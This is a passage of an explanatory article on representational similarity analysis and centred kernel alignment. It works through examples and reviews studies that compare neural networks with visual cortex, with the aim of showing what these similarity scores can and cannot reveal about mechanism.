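Each row gives one pattern per system, which we can treat as a point in space. The ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the animal's patterns for the cat and the dog is

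$$\sqrt{(8-7)^2 + (6-8)^2 + (1-2)^2} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$$

Four pictures make six pairs, so we calculate six distances in each system and rank them from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Distance in the animal (rank) | Distance in the classifier (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2.4 (1) | 1.4 (1) |
| Car and lorry | 3.7 (2) | 2.2 (2) |
| Cat and lorry | 9.8 (3) | 4.5 (4) |
| Dog and lorry | 10.2 (4) | 3.2 (3) |
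| Dog and car | 11.0 (5) | 5.0 (5) |
| Cat and car | 11.4 (6) | 6.4 (6) |

The last step is to measure how well the rankings agree. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> takes every two distances and checks whether both systems put them in the same order:

$$\tau_A = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

Six distances allow 15 comparisons. The systems differ on only one. The lorry is closer to the cat than to the dog in the animal, but closer to the dog in the classifier. The score is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

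Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because a scanner's signal may not be proportional to the underlying neural activity. They prefer τ<sub>A</sub> because other rank correlations can favour a crude model that predicts only the categories, even over the true model. Researchers can also use other measures of the distance between two patterns, commonly one minus their correlation.

Most of the 0.87 score comes from both systems separating animals from vehicles. Eight of the 15 comparisons are between a distance within one of these groups and a distance across the two groups, and the systems agree on all eight. If they had agreed on the other seven only by chance, the score would still have averaged 8/15, or 0.53. Any two systems that separate the groups are likely to get a similar score, however they do it.

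Nili and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data. They created 92 patterns with known distances, added noise to simulate scans of 12 people, and compared the result with several candidate tables of distances. The table of true distances scored significantly higher than every other candidate. RSA can therefore recover a set of distances from noisy recordings, but it is much less clear what researchers can learn from those distances about how a system works.

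### Rotating the activity

Different units can produce exactly the same distances. In system *A* below, one unit responds to animals and the other to large things. System *B* has the same activity rotated by 45 degrees, so its units are the mixtures (*A*1 + *A*2)/√2 and (*A*2 − *A*1)/√2.

| Picture | *A*1 (animal) | *A*2 (large) | *B*1 | *B*2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
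| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The mouse and the elephant are 1 apart in both systems, the mouse and the lorry are 1.41 apart in both, and the other four distances match too. This holds for any rotation *Q*, because *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix:

$$\|Qx - Qy\|^2 = (x-y)^T Q^T Q\,(x-y) = \|x-y\|^2$$

But no unit in *B* has the tuning curve of a unit in *A*. Unit *B*1 responds most to elephants and equally to mice and lorries, so it looks polysemantic. Silencing *A*1 removes the information about animals and leaves the information about size intact, whereas silencing *B*1 makes the system confuse elephants with bicycles. An experimenter therefore can't tell from even a perfect RSA score which units to lesion or what would happen.

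Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a measure of similarity should ignore rotations. Networks that differ only in the order of their units are equivalent in practice, and reordering units, like rotating, leaves distances unchanged. Training a simple network from random starting weights also doesn't favor one rotation over another. This is less true of networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero, because that operation acts on each unit separately. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 suggest that single units can matter in such networks.

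### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use a relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. Let *X* be a table of activity with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average, and let *Y* be the same for the other system. Then

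$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^T X\|_F^2}{\|X^T X\|_F \; \|Y^T Y\|_F}$$

where ‖*M*‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. Like RSA, CKA in effect compares two tables of relations between stimuli, but the entries are similarities instead of distances. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations as well as changes in the overall scale of the activity. For the cat, dog, car and lorry, it gives 0.93.

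Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by training ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. They were fairly sure that a layer in one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis. On transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well.

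CKA also showed that, in a classifier made eight times deeper than the basic design, more than half of the layers looked almost the same as the last one. If these layers added nothing, the information needed for the answer should already be available before them. Kornblith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. This experiment supported the CKA finding, which would earn the top grade on the scale Lindsay proposed for neuroscience tools.

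However, two networks can do exactly the same thing and still get a low score. If we multiply a layer's activity by any invertible matrix *A*, and the next layer's weights *W* by its inverse, the result doesn't change:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

In the system above, which has one unit for animals and one for size, suppose the size unit's activity is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10. Every later layer receives the same input, so the network gives the same answers, but CKA between the original and rescaled versions is only 0.71. CKA between the rescaled version and a third network, which has a size unit but no animal unit, is 0.99995. By this measure, the rescaled network is more similar to a network without an animal unit than to one that always gives the same answers.

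This happens because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. The size unit's activity is ten times larger, so its variance is a hundred times larger. Euclidean distances have the same bias. Kornblith and colleagues defend this bias by arguing that networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their high-variance directions, and that networks tend to learn those directions first. They also prove that a measure that ignored all such rescaling would give every comparison the same score once the systems had at least as many independent patterns of activity as stimuli. A brain-imaging experiment can easily record thousands of voxels while showing fewer than a hundred pictures.

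There is a good reason for the bias toward high-variance directions, but how much a direction matters to a network also depends on the downstream weights applied to it. An experimenter can look up these weights in an artificial network and use lesions to test what the direction does, whereas in a brain the weights are usually unknown.

### Matching networks to visual cortex

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) was an early success in comparing brains with image classifiers, published five years before Kornblith and colleagues applied CKA to networks. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 model representations with activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. The brain data were scans of people looking at 96 pictures and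 electrode recordings from two monkeys that had seen 92 of them. The model representations included the eight layers of a classifier now known as AlexNet, which had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The table gives some of the τ<sub>A</sub> scores.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the object | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
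| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (class scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, remixed and reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

These numbers look low partly because brain recordings are noisy. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte estimated that a perfect model of human IT would score between 0.26 and 0.48, a range called the noise ceiling. Layer 7 fell just short of this range. The score rose almost steadily from layer 1 to layer 7, which fits the idea that later layers of the network resemble later stages of the visual system. A 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues supported this with a different method. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), the study used linear regression to predict monkey recordings from a network. Middle layers best predicted an intermediate visual area called V4, and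 the top layer best predicted IT.

The brain data separated animate from inanimate things, as in the 2008 comparison of people and monkeys. They also grouped human and animal faces together, although these look very different. The older models mostly lacked these groups, while AlexNet had them to some extent. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model of IT may need to learn from many labelled pictures. But AlexNet also had a different design from the older models and far more training, so the comparison can't show how much the labels contributed. Training one design on the same pictures with and without labels would isolate their effect.

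For the last row of the table, the researchers trained three simple classifiers on layer 7 to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They then weighted these classifiers and the network's layers to match human IT as closely as possible. They tested the result on pictures they hadn't used to set the weights, so the high score isn't just a product of fitting the weights to particular pictures. It shows that AlexNet contains the information needed to build distances like those in IT, but not that AlexNet arranges the information that way, since changing the weight of a direction can change the distances completely.

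The silhouettes' score for monkey IT was highly significant and more than half of AlexNet's best, even though a silhouette has no fur, eyes or colour and nobody would propose it as a theory of vision. The significance test only compares a model's score with what it would get if the pictures' labels were shuffled, so almost anything that distinguishes animals from objects will pass. It is more useful to compare a model with other models on the same pictures, as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did.

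### A known network in the brain's place

If a high similarity score means that a model works like the brain, a model that works exactly like the brain should get the highest score. Nobody can check this with a real brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain recordings with activity from an artificial network whose design they knew, and tested whether similarity scores could identify that design.

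Han and colleagues used six image classifiers. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), and a fourth, CORnet-S, was recurrent, meaning that it feeds activity back into earlier steps. The other two were a vision transformer and a "mixer", which alternates between combining information across patches of the picture and within them. Each network was used as the target in turn. The candidates included a network of the same design as the target, trained on the same pictures from different starting weights. For the mixer, this candidate was an exact copy of the target. The researchers recorded 3,000 of the target's units in each layer, without noise. In a real experiment, researchers might have noisy recordings from a few hundred neurons and no guarantee that the right model is among the candidates.

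Linear regression predicts each of the target's units from a weighted sum of the candidate's units and is scored on new pictures. It picked the right design for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The most worrying mistake was to match ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, with the recurrent CORnet-S, because a neuroscientist would have concluded that the target was recurrent. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study that argued for recurrent connections in the brain's visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted neural activity better.

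CKA did better, always giving the right design the highest score, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when Han and colleagues recorded all the target's units, which is encouraging for brain scans that cover a whole region.

The pictures also affected how clearly a score singled out the right design. The study measured this with the selectivity index for single units, using the right design in place of the preferred class and the wrong designs in place of the other classes. If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and realistic synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. Neuroscientists often use texture and noise to study the early visual areas, so they may be comparing models on pictures that separate them poorly. But the study used only 135 texture and noise images,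 and at least 3,000 of every other kind. Repeating the test with 135 photographs would show how much of the difference comes from the number of pictures.

Neuroscientists usually have broader questions than which of six networks is the right one, such as whether the brain does something like convolution or something like a transformer's attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture directly. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, leaving out any candidate with the target's exact design. The table shows the number of layers in each target for which the two families' average scores did not differ significantly.

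| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, the families' scores overlapped in almost every layer. A researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could easily get the wrong answer, depending on which two they chose.

This makes it hard to conclude much from how models rank on real brains. Han and colleagues compared a range of networks with monkey recordings and found that, in three of the four visual areas, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where the best three models had a front end that copies known properties of V1. AlexNet also predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. These two scores aren't exactly comparable,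 because neurons and artificial units may not be equally easy to predict. Still, if two networks of the same design don't predict each other any better than this, even a model with the right design may not score higher on the brain.

Han and colleagues recommend looking for pictures on which rival designs make different predictions. For example, changing one corner of a picture could affect how early units respond to the opposite corner in a network that connects everything to everything, but it shouldn't in a network with only local connections. One such experiment might reveal more about the design than a small difference in average scores.

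### Pictures that make different systems look alike

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that the choice of pictures can raise or lower the similarity score between two systems without any change to either system. In their simplest case, each picture has two features, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. One system treats pictures as similar if their points are close together. The other compares only the points' directions from the origin, regardless of their distance from it.

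In an invented example, birds lie around the point (1, 4), bicycles around (4, 1), dogs around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (4, 4). This arrangement produces both effects that Dujmović and colleagues describe.

| Pictures | Distance between the groups | Angle between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | 4.2 | 62° |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | 4.2 | 0° |

With birds and bicycles, both systems separate the groups, so their tables look alike and RSA gives a high score. With dogs and aeroplanes, the system that uses distance still separates the groups, but the system that uses direction mixes them, and the score falls. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading high score a mimic effect and the score's dependence on the pictures a modulation effect. An experimenter who tested only birds and bicycles would have no sign that the systems work differently.

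The same can happen with real pictures if two features vary together. Suppose a brain recognises animals by their shape and a network recognises them by their surface texture. Animals tend to differ from vehicles in both, so pairs of pictures that are far apart in shape are also far apart in texture. The two tables of distances will then agree although the brain and the network use different information. Dujmović and colleagues report both effects in comparisons that include recordings from human and monkey cortex. They argue that mimic effects are likely in practice because standard sets of pictures have nested categories. Researchers can correct only for features they know vary with the category.

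*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses this argument to explain why deep networks often get high RSA scores against visual cortex yet fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. The scores may come partly from features that vary together in ordinary pictures. The paper proposes changing the pictures so that these features no longer vary together. For example, a picture of a car covered in fur would separate shape from texture. A brain that relies on shape should represent it as similar to other cars, while a network that relies on texture should represent it as similar to cats.

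These demonstrations show that a high score isn't enough to infer a shared mechanism, but they don't measure how much of any published score is a mimic effect. For Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's pictures, the silhouettes partly answer that question. AlexNet scored well above them, so it must match IT in something more than outlines. That could still be texture or another property that correlates with the categories.

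### Networks with the same task and different geometry

RSA can also make systems look different even though they solve a problem in much the same way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained recurrent networks on three tasks that neuroscientists use to study memory and movement. They combined four designs, two activation functions (the function each unit applies to its total input), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each combination from 30 random starting points, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

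In one task, the network received three inputs, each usually 0 but occasionally jumping to 1 or −1, and had to keep reporting the last non-zero value of each. The team compared the networks' activity patterns with a form of canonical correlation analysis, and CKA gave similar results. The networks grouped clearly by design and activation function, although nearly all of them did the task well.

To study how the activity changed over time, the researchers then searched each network for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same from one step to the next if the input doesn't change. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. These are attractors, like those in Hinton and Shallice's reading network. Activity that strays slightly from a corner returns to it, which is how the network keeps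 the values in memory. Between the corners were unstable fixed points, from which a small push sends the activity to one corner or another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped which fixed points lead to which, and the maps were very similar across all the designs.

In another task, the networks had to produce a wave at a requested frequency, and in all of them activity circled a fixed point at about the right speed. The networks were less alike in the third task, which was to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. They kept the running total along a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of these points differed between the two activation functions. Some designs also spread the total over many more directions of activity than others.

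On the third task, trained networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero were, on average, more similar to untrained networks of the same kind than to trained networks with the other activation function, which squeezes activity between −1 and 1. The similarity score depended more on the type of unit than on whether the network could do the task. Lindsay cites these results as a reason to doubt that RSA and similar tools help much in finding mechanisms.

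Some of the agreement between the maps is built into the method. A map keeps only the fixed points and the routes between them, and a measure that discards so much detail will find more agreement than one that keeps it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could also compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they left out a minority (less than 10% in the memory task). But the map is still enough to explain how a network holds a memory and to predict how it will respond to a perturbation. Getting such a map from a brain would be far harder. The team could run each network from any starting pattern, while a neuroscientist would have to infer the fixed points from recordings or a limited number of perturbations.

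### What RSA could show on a chip

Jonas and Kording did not run RSA on the 6502, but we can work out the result for a single register from how it stores numbers.

A register has eight wires, each either 0 or 1, so the squared distance between two of its patterns is the number of digits that differ. The numbers 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) differ in all eight digits, while 0 and 128 differ in only one, so RSA would place 128 much closer to 0 than to 127. Such distances are a clue to the notation. When the 6502 does decimal arithmetic, it uses four wires for each decimal digit. The numbers 15 and 16 then differ in two places, compared with five in ordinary binary, so the table of distances would show which notation a program was using. These distances would stay the same if some of the wires used a low voltage for 1, as happens with every other carry in some adders.

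In Marr's terms, this is information about representation, not about the steps that turn one number into another or the parts that carry out those steps. After every instruction, an accurate 6502 emulator running on a laptop has the same numbers in its simulated registers as the chip has in its real ones. The two tables of distances would therefore be identical, even though the laptop's circuits are quite different. One could correctly conclude that the two machines represent numbers in the same way, but not that they add them with the same circuit.

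The experimenter would also need to know which eight wires to record and which numbers to compare. Using all 3,510 transistors wouldn't help, because eight wires contribute very little to a distance measured over thousands of parts. The recordings would also have to be made at the same point in the clock cycle, or the largest distances would mostly reflect differences in clock timing.
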